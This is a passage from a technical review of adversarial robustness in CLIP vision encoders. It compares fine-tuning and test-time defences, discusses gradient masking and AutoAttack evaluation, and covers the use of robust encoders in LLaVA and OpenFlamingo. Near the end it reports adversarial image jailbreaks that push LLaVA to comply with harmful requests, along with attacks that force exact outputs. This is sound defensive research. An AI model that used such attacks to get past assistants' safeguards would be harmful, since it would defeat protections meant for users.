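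At the same training radius, FARE is more accurate than TeCoA on clean images because its loss keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP. FARE-2 is 7.0 points more accurate than TeCoA-2 on clean images but 6.5 points less robust at 4/255. Comparing encoders with similar clean accuracy is more informative. FARE-4 and TeCoA-2 are within 1.1 points of each other on clean images, but FARE-4 is more robust by 2.3 points at 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255. If you can accept a drop of about 12 points in clean accuracy, FARE is the better choice, at least for images unlike ImageNet's.

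The order reverses on ImageNet itself, where TeCoA-2 scores 80.2% on clean images and 37.3% on adversarial images at 4/255, compared with 70.4% and 33.3% for FARE-4. Unlike FARE, TeCoA uses ImageNet's labels during fine-tuning.

### Results by dataset

The averages combine very different results. All figures in this table are percentages, and the last two columns are for attacks at 4/255:

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | FARE-2, clean | TeCoA-2, clean | FARE-4, clean | TeCoA-4, clean | FARE-4, attacked | TeCoA-4, attacked |
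| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 75.2 | 33.3 | 44.3 |
| STL-10 (everyday categories) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 84.7 | 78.4 | 64.1 | 60.9 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 76.1 | 50.7 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art) | 87.9 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 74.3 | 40.6 | 41.9 |
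| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 59.6 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 60.7 | 56.5 | 50.3 | 20.2 | 21.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 38.0 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 51.8 | 58.1 | 38.4 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 70.5 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 31.8 | 26.7 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 11.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
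| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 22.5 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| PatchCamelyon (tissue) | 52.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 |

Robustness transfers best to datasets of everyday objects. Under attack, FARE-4 keeps about three quarters of its clean accuracy on STL-10 and Caltech101, but about a fifth or less on datasets of cars, flowers and aircraft. The names of two similar aircraft have similar text embeddings, so an attack only has to move the image's embedding slightly to make the wrong name a better match.

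Cat and dog breeds are also hard to tell apart, yet FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 both stay above 50% on Oxford Pets. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so fine-tuning trained the encoders to distinguish breeds under attack, but not aircraft models.

Whether FARE-4 or TeCoA-2 scores higher also depends on the dataset. On clean images, FARE-4 leads by 13.7 points on cars, 8.0 on aircraft and 6.3 on flowers, where the categories are finer than most of ImageNet's. TeCoA-2 leads by 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 on EuroSAT. On CIFAR-10, most of FARE-4's loss in accuracy seems to come from its larger training radius, since FARE-2 scores 11.8 points higher.

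EuroSAT has ten classes of land use and land cover, so guessing would get about 10% right. CLIP's clean accuracy of 62.6% drops to 25.4% with FARE-2 and 18.3% with FARE-4. FARE trains the new encoder to match the old one only on ImageNet images, few of which resemble satellite views.

Part of the drop can occur without attacks. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on clean TinyImageNet images, and its EuroSAT accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.6%. Training on web images did not prevent a drop either, as their later AdvFLYP-full encoder, trained on a million web image-text pairs, scored 24.4%, compared with 38.3% for the original CLIP.

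EuroSAT scores are also unstable even before fine-tuning. Adding random noise of up to 4/255 to each image raised the original ViT-B/32's accuracy from 42.6% to 53.2%. A change in this score is therefore weaker evidence about an encoder than the same change on a dataset where CLIP is more reliable.

PatchCamelyon distorts the robust averages. All four fine-tuned encoders score about 50% on its clean images, the same as guessing. FARE-4 also scores 50.2% under attack, probably because it gives almost every image the same label. Without this dataset, FARE-4 averages 31.0% at 4/255 and TeCoA-4 averages 30.9%, so FARE-4's small lead almost disappears.

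### ImageNet and its variants

Several test sets keep ImageNet's class names but use different pictures, which helps to show how much of the robustness depends on ImageNet's own style of photograph. Xing and colleagues used them to compare PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP-full. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and settings. The attack was PGD-10 at 1/255:

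| Test set | CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP-full, clean | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP-full, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% | 39.4% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-S | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
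| Average of the four variants | 41.9% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 20.6% |

PMG-AFT leads on ImageNet by 9.3 points on clean images and 8.3 points under attack, but it trails slightly on both measures on the ImageNet variants. Its advantage therefore depends on the photographs as well as the class names.

PMG-AFT keeps 68% of its clean accuracy under attack on ImageNet-R (art) and ImageNet-S (sketches), compared with 64% on ImageNet, 45% on ObjectNet and 24% on ImageNet-A. Xing and colleagues' conclusion that its robustness transfers poorly to other kinds of image is therefore true of ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but less so of art and sketches.

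PMG-AFT also beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, even though it loses accuracy on every variant. TeCoA-2 does the same on the larger encoder. Making an encoder robust tends to lower its clean accuracy on every dataset, but the fine-tuning also trains it on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples, which can more than make up for the loss on ImageNet itself. Those labels help less on datasets with different pictures or categories.

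Fine-tuning without attacks also lowers accuracy on other datasets. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on clean TinyImageNet images, its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 77.1% on TinyImageNet but fell from 61.5% to 55.8% on average over 16 other datasets. TeCoA averaged 40.3% on those datasets, so in this setting the drop without attacks was about a quarter of TeCoA's.

Unexpectedly, FARE also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet in that experiment, to 73.6%, although it uses no labels. Neither of Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoders beat CLIP on ImageNet, so the FARE baseline in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* may differ from the original method.

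AdvFLYP-full also lost more than half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, even though it never trained on ImageNet's labels. Training on those labels therefore does not explain all of the lost accuracy.

### The sensitivity objection

In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP robust by dulling its response to pixels. They measured how far an image's embedding moves when they add random noise n:

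$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

On clean images from 16 datasets, adversarially fine-tuned encoders had τ values lower than the original CLIP's "by orders of magnitude". In Xing and colleagues' tests, FARE stayed more sensitive than TeCoA and PMG-AFT and was less robust. They believe the lower sensitivity is the main reason these encoders resist attacks. They worry that an encoder that is insensitive to small changes will also miss fine detail that matters, and so waste some of what CLIP learned in pretraining. They recommend using adversarial fine-tuning cautiously, and not as the only defence.

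Robustness implies low sensitivity almost by definition. Random noise within the radius is one of the changes an attacker could make, so if no permitted change moves an embedding far, random noise can't either. Low sensitivity doesn't imply that the encoder has become less expressive, because τ compares an image with a noisy copy of itself, not with an image of something else.

Clean accuracy is a better measure of what the encoder can still distinguish. On the ViT-L/14, FARE-2 keeps 92% of CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy and TeCoA-4 keeps 74%, so robust encoders can lose very different amounts of useful information. The large losses on aircraft and satellite images would be expected if the encoders had lost fine detail. But clean fine-tuning on TinyImageNet also lowered aircraft accuracy, from 20.1% to 14.0%, so a narrow training set is part of the cause.

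### Counterattacks at test time

Xing and colleagues propose leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and correcting each image before classifying it. Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), relies on what they call false stability, their finding that a little random noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images. They suggest this happens because PGD pushes an image to a point where the encoder responds very strongly in one direction, and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction.

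For each image, the method works as follows:

1. The program adds random noise of up to 4/255 and computes τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, the program treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy copy.
3. If τ is lower, PGD changes the pixels by up to 4/255 so as to move the embedding as far as possible from where it was:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 4/255} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

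4. The program averages the perturbations from all the steps, with more weight on later ones, adds the result to the image and classifies it.

With two steps, the initial noise gets a weight of about 2%, the first step 12% and the second 87%. The search needs no label and closely resembles the attack that FARE uses in training, except that the user runs it to move away from the attacker's embedding.

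The following averages are for a ViT-B/32 on 16 datasets under PGD-10. For the tests at 4/255, Xing and colleagues trained the other methods at that radius and gave TTC five steps instead of two:

| Defence | Clean, 1/255 settings | Attacked at 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 settings | Attacked at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 35.6% | 10.0% |
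| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% | 37.6% | 10.7% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 46.2% | 3.7% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 20.6% |

TTC beats all three fine-tuned encoders in every column. Its average accuracy on clean images is 1.8 points below undefended CLIP's with two steps and 5.5 points below with five, but some datasets lose far more. Clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five, and accuracy on Oxford Pets fell by 22.7 points with five. Clean ImageNet images tend to have low values of τ, so TTC treats many of them as attacked and counterattacks them unnecessarily.

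The method also makes every classification slower. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, timed the five-step version at 20.7 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 3.6 seconds for CLIP alone. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured a smaller increase, from 0.06 to 0.08 seconds per image. But 0.06 seconds is very slow for a ViT-B/32 on an A100, so most of that time was probably spent on other processing.

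### Attackers who know of the defence

In the tests above, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but did not know that the user would correct the image. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this the common way to test such defences and argues that it is realistic, since an attacker can download CLIP but may not know what a particular user has added to it. A defence that relies on the attacker not knowing about it can fail once the attacker finds out.

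Xing and colleagues recognise the problem and describe an attack whose objective includes an approximate one-step counterattack, so that PGD searches for an image that stays misclassified after the counterattack. They don't report results for this attack.

Su and Balogh did test attacks of this kind, both on TTC and on their own method, ATAC. ATAC flips and rotates the image, averages the resulting shifts in the embedding, and uses that average to estimate the direction back to the correct class. Kim and Um tested MAC, which makes a second, slightly altered view of the image, counterattacks both views, and averages the predictions. The counterattack is stronger if the embedding is sensitive to such alterations.

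The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255. Su and Balogh's figures are averages over six datasets, with PGD-10 as the ordinary attack. Kim and Um's are averages over ten datasets, with PGD-100:

| Defence | Tested by | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTC | Su and Balogh | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | Su and Balogh | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| TTC | Kim and Um | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| MAC | Kim and Um | 45.2% | 17.5% |

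TTC retains almost no robustness against an attacker who knows about the defense, even though Kim and Um designed their attack for MAC, not TTC. MAC does better, but its 17.5% may be too high because the attack's gradients don't account for how MAC changes the image. An attack with more accurate gradients might do more damage.

MAC's score against unaware attackers also depends heavily on small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports that robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0% without them. Perturbations that PGD computes for one position of the image often stop working when the image moves slightly. An aware attacker can allow for this by averaging over many such movements.

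TTC has low robust accuracy under strong attacks, even when the attacker doesn't know it is in use. Its accuracy is 6.8% under PGD-100, and *TTP* (2025) also reports an average of 6.8% under a strong attack. *TTP* attributes this to the detection step, which misses many attacked images. TTC does no better with a larger encoder, averaging 4.3% over eight datasets on a ViT-L/14.

Some of the high scores are suspicious. Across 13 datasets, ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly but only 60.2% of clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation points away from the correct class, and ATAC can use that direction to recover the class. Networks that suffer catastrophic overfitting use the same kind of clue. When Su and Balogh raised the attack radius from 4/255 to 127.5/255, ATAC's accuracy over six datasets rose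 from 81.4% to 88.7%.

True robustness can't increase with the radius, because an attacker with a larger radius can still use any of the smaller perturbations. A rising score means the attack is not finding the worst images. The same warning applies to *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which reports a newer test-time defence. On CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy rises from 74.3% at 1/255 to 84.5% at 16/255, while TTC's falls from 24.4% to 5.4%.

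### The case for fine-tuning

A fine-tuned encoder's protection is entirely in its weights, which the attacker already has in the standard tests. FARE-4's 32.4% at 4/255 comes from an attack on the model a user would run, while TTC's comparable scores come from attacks on the undefended CLIP.

The fine-tuned models in the comparison with TTC were also weaker than they needed to be, because Xing and colleagues trained them only on TinyImageNet. The AdvFLYP experiments used the same encoder, and 14 of the same 16 datasets, but trained the baselines on ImageNet. Averages over those 14 datasets under PGD-10 at 1/255 are:

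| Defence | Training images | Clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | TinyImageNet | 39.9% | 25.5% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.4% | 33.8% |
| PMG-AFT | TinyImageNet | 42.2% | 28.0% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.3% | 35.9% |
| AdvFLYP-full | One million web pairs | 55.8% | 39.2% |
| TTC | None | 61.0% | 38.2% |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet raises both older methods' clean accuracy by about 12 points and their robust accuracy by about 8. With ImageNet, AdvFLYP-full slightly exceeds TTC's robust accuracy, even though TTC is tested against an attacker unaware of the defence. TTC is still about five points more accurate on clean images, which is the strongest argument in its favour. Xing led the work on both methods, and the AdvFLYP paper calls adversarial fine-tuning "still the most straightforward and effective method" for making such models robust.

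Fine-tuning can also take less compute than counterattacks over the life of a system. In the units used earlier for training compute, a FARE run takes 48 for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or about 61 million in total. A fine-tuned encoder then runs at the same speed as the original, while a two-step counterattack adds about five units per image. After roughly 12 million counterattacked images, the counterattacks have used as much compute as the fine-tuning.

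Xing and colleagues also combined the two defences by adding TTC to their fine-tuned encoders. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE and from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA, while clean accuracy fell by about a percentage point or less. They again assumed an attacker unaware of TTC. Against an aware attacker, the fine-tuned encoder should still offer some protection when the counterattack fails, but the attacker might be able to exploit the changes of up to 4/255 that the counterattack makes to pixels.

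## Whether the measured robustness is real

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might cause more errors. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the score by a few points for most of the encoders described so far, but for TGA-ZSR, one group of researchers saw it drop from 37.9% to 0.07%.

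### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients lead an attack such as PGD away from images within the radius that would fool the model. Some designers cause this directly by adding a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. Training can also cause it by accident, because hiding a weakness from the training attack lowers the loss just as well as removing the weakness. Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case of this accidental masking.

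Running the attack for longer doesn't always help. In the earlier example of a bent loss surface, the loss peaked at a distance of 4 and was back at its starting value at 8. An attack with a step size of 8 jumps to the far end, where the slope points backwards, so its next step returns it to the start. It repeats this for as long as it runs, so PGD-100 does no better than PGD-2. A step size of 4 would reach the peak in one step.

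The PGD-100 test that Yu and colleagues used for TGA-ZSR has a similar limitation. It starts from the original image, and its radius and step size are both 1/255, so each pixel value can only stay the same or move up or down by the full radius. Even undefended CLIP kept 4.9% accuracy under this test, compared with 0.09% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack reduces its step size as it runs and includes a gradient-free attack, so much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD is a strong sign of gradient masking.

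### TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack

TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to keep its text-guided attention maps close to the original CLIP's. Xing and colleagues retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet to compare it with AdvFLYP. The table gives averages over 14 datasets at 1/255. CW-10 is a ten-step attack that compares the correct class's score with the wrong classes' scores instead of using cross-entropy.

| Encoder | Clean | PGD-10 | CW-10 | AutoAttack |
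| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 38.2% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP-full | 55.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

TGA-ZSR ranks second under PGD-10 but is no better than undefended CLIP under AutoAttack. The other fine-tuned encoders lose two points or less between the two attacks, so a general fault in the AutoAttack runs is unlikely. Cross-entropy gradients that round to zero can't fully explain the gap, because CW-10, which doesn't use cross-entropy, also failed to break TGA-ZSR.

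Xing and colleagues suggest that TGA-ZSR may have overfitted to the training radius, since it also does poorly under PGD at larger radii. Such overfitting can't explain a score of 0.07% at the training radius. Gradient masking is a better explanation, although they don't mention it or report which of AutoAttack's four attacks broke the model.

TGA-ZSR's inventors report a very different result. Their original paper gives it 30.9% under AutoAttack at 1/255, and Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, the journal extension, give 30.8%. But these scores belong to a different model from the one behind the main results. For the AutoAttack test, they trained a new version with a smaller β, the weight of the loss term for the clean image's attention map. They did the same for Comp-TGA, a newer method that adds a second map from the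 prompt "This is not a photo of a [class]":

| Model | β | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TGA-ZSR, main version | 0.05 | 56.4% | 42.1% | – |
| TGA-ZSR, AutoAttack version | 0.009 | 50.4% | – | 30.8% |
| Comp-TGA, main version | 0.10 | 55.4% | 44.5% | – |
| Comp-TGA, AutoAttack version | 0.07 | 48.9% | – | 31.4% |

The extension describes both values of β for TGA-ZSR as the best on held-out TinyImageNet images under PGD at 1/255, but it is very unlikely that both are.

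The missing PGD score for the AutoAttack version is probably about 31%, because a model with nearly the same settings scored 31.4%. The PGD and AutoAttack scores would then be close, so this version's robustness looks real. The lead that made TGA-ZSR stand out appears only at larger values of β. In the original paper's search, raising β from 0.03 to 0.05 increased the PGD-100 score from 31.6% to 42.0%, but no model in that higher range has an AutoAttack score.

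An independent result is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on TinyImageNet as a baseline for SAFT, and this baseline had neither the high PGD score nor the collapse under AutoAttack.

The journal extension also describes an adaptive attack, designed for the specific defence, which tries to disturb the attention map as well as the prediction. TGA-ZSR scored 39.6% under it, so the version tested was probably the main one. The attack still follows the model's gradients, so gradient masking could defeat it too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive attacks may need refinement to show how vulnerable the model really is.

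The conflict is unresolved. Xing and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet, used batches of 256 instead of 128, tested on 14 datasets instead of 16, and don't state β. If they used β = 0.05, both sets of results could be correct, with masking at the larger β and little or none at the smaller one. Training on ImageNet could also have caused the masking. Running AutoAttack on the main TinyImageNet version would largely resolve the conflict. Until someone does, that version's 42.1% is weak evidence of robustness.

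Both groups found that TGA-ZSR loses its lead at twice the training radius, even under PGD. At that radius, 2/255, Xing and colleagues measured 9.3% for TGA-ZSR and 17.9% for TeCoA, while Yu and colleagues measured 11.5% and 14.2%.

AutoAttack scores can conflict for other methods too. The PMG-AFT paper reported a score of 10.3% for TeCoA after training on TinyImageNet, while Yu and colleagues reported 26.6% with the same training set, radius and number of test datasets. The two papers' PGD scores for TeCoA differ by only about a point. Different versions of AutoAttack could contribute to such gaps. For example, Schlarmann and colleagues note that the original TeCoA paper used a weaker, untargeted form of one of AutoAttack's losses.

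### Attack steps, precision and sample size

The number of attack steps matters most when the attacker has a demanding goal, such as making LLaVA output an exact sentence. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried this at 2/255 on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, they succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000, so the shorter attack would have made the undefended model look more robust than it is. The longer attack almost never succeeded against the robust encoders. This is good evidence that their robustness is real, because the same attack always succeeded against the original encoder.

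Numerical precision can also weaken an attack. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, which makes the computation faster but rounds values within about 0.00000003 of zero to zero. The attack doesn't change a pixel whose gradient rounds to zero, so the precision used in the test can hide gradients even if the model doesn't.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA's captions and answers in stages. They first ran 100-step attacks in half precision, using several correct captions or answers as labels, and set aside every image whose score fell below a threshold. They then attacked the remaining images in single precision (32 bits), which is slower but stronger. For visual question answering, they also ran targeted attacks in single precision.

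Slow attacks limit how many images a test can include. With 500 images per task, a score near 30% has a 95% margin of error of about four points. Even if none of the 150 exact-sentence attacks on an encoder succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 2%.

Averages over many datasets are more precise. With 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets, the margin of error for FARE-4's average at 4/255 is about 0.7 points, so its 0.5-point lead over TeCoA-4 could be due to chance. These margins account only for the choice of images, and repeated training runs add further variation, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points for Comp-TGA under PGD-100.

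### Radius 1/255 and radius 4/255

Papers on CLIP often call an encoder robust after testing it only at 1/255. At that radius, an attacker limited to 8-bit images can change each pixel value by at most one, compared with four at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues consider changes of 2/255 completely invisible, while a user who looks closely might notice changes of 4/255.

Most of the robustness from training at 1/255 is gone at 4/255. These are AutoAttack scores from Xing and colleagues' comparison, in which every encoder trained at 1/255:

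| Encoder | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FARE | 21.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 32.2% | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| AdvFLYP-full | 37.7% | 20.4% | 4.0% |

The ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 4/255 kept about 32% at that radius. They are also larger and were trained with ten attack steps, so the training radius may not explain the whole difference.

### Conflicting scores for FARE

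FARE's low scores in this table are surprising. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained ViT-B/32 encoders at 1/255, and when they tested them at that radius, FARE nearly matched TeCoA, which scored 38.2% on 13 zero-shot datasets. In Xing and colleagues' re-evaluation, FARE trails TeCoA by 11 points.

The different test datasets probably explain some of FARE's drop, since TeCoA's score is also six points lower in the re-evaluation. But a similar drop for FARE would have left the two nearly level. The remaining gap probably comes from training:

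| Setting | Schlarmann and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack steps in training | 10 | 2 |
| Length of training | 2 epochs | Until 10 epochs bring no improvement |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Not stated |

Xing and colleagues say they used these settings in all their experiments, but they built the baselines from released code, so their FARE run may have kept some of the original settings.

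If the training attack did use only two steps, this is the most likely cause. Early in training, the first step against FARE's loss is largely wasted because its direction depends mostly on the random start. That leaves one useful step, whereas both steps are useful against TeCoA's loss. A weak training attack would also explain why FARE's clean accuracy is only 2.6 points below CLIP's. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the number of steps.

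Yu and colleagues also report low FARE scores, 18.3% under PGD-100 and 19.8% under AutoAttack, but their baseline is probably not FARE as its inventors describe it. Like the FARE baseline in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, it beat the original CLIP on clean TinyImageNet images without using labels, by 77.5% to 57.3%. The training time is also odd, because even a two-step attack should make FARE take at least twice as long as fine-tuning on clean images, yet each batch took 0.25 seconds for FARE and 0.21 for clean fine-tuning.

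Neither re-evaluation is therefore a reliable measure of FARE's robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues have released their code and robust encoders, so other groups can test those encoders directly or check that one they retrain performs similarly.

### Other kinds of perturbation

All the image attacks above limit the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), but an attacker might prefer to change a few pixels a lot. A limit on the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, allows this. Changing one value by 64/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 0.25 but is 16 times an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 stays within that ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 norm of 6.1. Robustness under one limit is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other.

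Few published tests of these encoders use norms other than ℓ∞. Schlarmann and colleagues' main experiments use only ℓ∞ attacks, as do the TGA-ZSR and AdvFLYP papers. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of evaluation methods, compares 38 systems and includes an ℓ2 group for conventional image classifiers, but its groups of vision-language models use only ℓ∞.

Some tests change the attacker's knowledge or goal instead. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked images at 4/255 using OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, then gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's COCO caption score on these images was 25.5 with the original CLIP and 108.8 with FARE-4. This shows that FARE-4 resists attacked images made for another model, which is easier than resisting an attack on FARE-4 itself.

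They also used images as jailbreaks, meant to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. The table gives the number of successes on 40 requests:

| Radius | Original CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No perturbation | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

The robust encoders help, but the results at a radius of 32/255 are suspiciously good. That is eight times the training radius, yet the attack hardly did better than an unaltered image. The attack may be too weak for these encoders, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that the test might overestimate robustness.

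Yu and colleagues' object-detection test has a similar problem. They used a separate detector to find candidate boxes, cropped the image to each box and attacked the crops at 8/255 before CLIP labelled them. For TeCoA, the average overlap with the correct boxes fell only from 0.454 to 0.448, although its classification accuracy at that radius was 1.7%. Because the attack did not affect the detector, the overlap score is weak evidence of whether CLIP still recognised the objects.

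### What a trustworthy evaluation must include

All the scores for a method must come from the same trained weights. The journal extension reports 42.6% for TGA-ZSR, averaged over clean images and three attacks, but the AutoAttack score in that average comes from a different model from the other scores.

An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. Xing and colleagues also report an average over their three attacks, 25.4% for TGA-ZSR, but that average gives partial credit for images that the model misclassifies under one or two of them.

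The attacks should include the full AutoAttack and, for any unusual defence, an attack designed to get around it. Evaluators should keep adding steps and trying other step sizes until the number of misclassified images stops rising, then repeat the attack in single precision on the images the model still classifies correctly. They should also test at several radii, some very large. At 127.5/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so a score well above chance, like that of the test-time defence ATAC, means the attack has failed.

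Comparisons with older methods need either their published weights or retrained versions that match the original results. Papers should report the number of test images and the variation between training runs, and should test against attacks in at least one norm other than the one used in training.

Such testing takes a lot of compute. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on an H100 GPU to test one large classifier on 1,000 images. They propose a score that takes much less compute and measures how well a model's gradients line up with the visible structure of an image. It ranked 83% to 85% of model pairs in the same order as attack-based tests. But masking could distort the gradients behind this score too, so it is better suited to choosing which models to attack first, as Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest.

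## Putting a robust encoder into a vision-language assistant

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are large vision-language models (LVLMs), assistants in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. Both use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Replacing that encoder with an adversarially fine-tuned copy can make the assistant more robust without training any other part, if the copy's output stays close to the original's.

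### How the assistants use CLIP

LLaVA-1.5 joins CLIP to Vicuna, a language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The encoder cuts a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. A small connecting layer converts these into vectors of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. Vicuna then reads the image vectors and the question as one sequence and generates the answer token by token. With φ for the encoder, g for the connecting layer and q for the question, the probability of an answer y is

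$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_t p_{\text{LM}}\left(y_t \mid g(\phi(x)), \, q, \, y_{<t}\right)$$

OpenFlamingo connects CLIP to a different language model, MPT-7B, through cross-attention. Extra layers inside the language model let it use the image vectors when processing each word, without inserting them into the text sequence.

Both assistants keep CLIP's weights frozen during training. LLaVA's training first adjusts the connecting layer on image-text pairs, then adjusts that layer and the language model together on example instructions and answers. Everything after the encoder therefore learns to interpret that particular encoder's vectors.

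The formula depends on the image only through φ(x). So if an encoder maps both a clean image and its attacked version to CLIP's original vector for the clean image, as FARE aims to do, the assistant's answer stays the same.

TeCoA changes the vectors much more. The language model was not trained on such inputs and may interpret them as a different picture. In an example from Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA correctly describes a clean photograph of a busy street when it uses the original CLIP or FARE-4, but with TeCoA-4 it describes a large group of people in a parking lot.

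### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B on two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering datasets, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The TextVQA questions are about text in the image. They changed only the encoder in each assistant. They attacked 500 random images per dataset and measured clean scores on all available images.

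The staged attacks from the previous section used all five human-written captions of each image and set the image aside once its CIDEr score fell below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k. For questions, they used the five most common human answers and then tried to force the reply "Maybe" or "Word".

The table averages scores across all four datasets. These averages combine CIDEr scores, which can exceed 100, with percentages of correct answers, so they are only useful for comparing encoders.

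| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |

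On clean images, LLaVA loses 5.1 points with FARE-2 and 14.6 with TeCoA-2. FARE-4 also beats TeCoA-2 in every LLaVA column, even though FARE-4 was trained with a larger radius.

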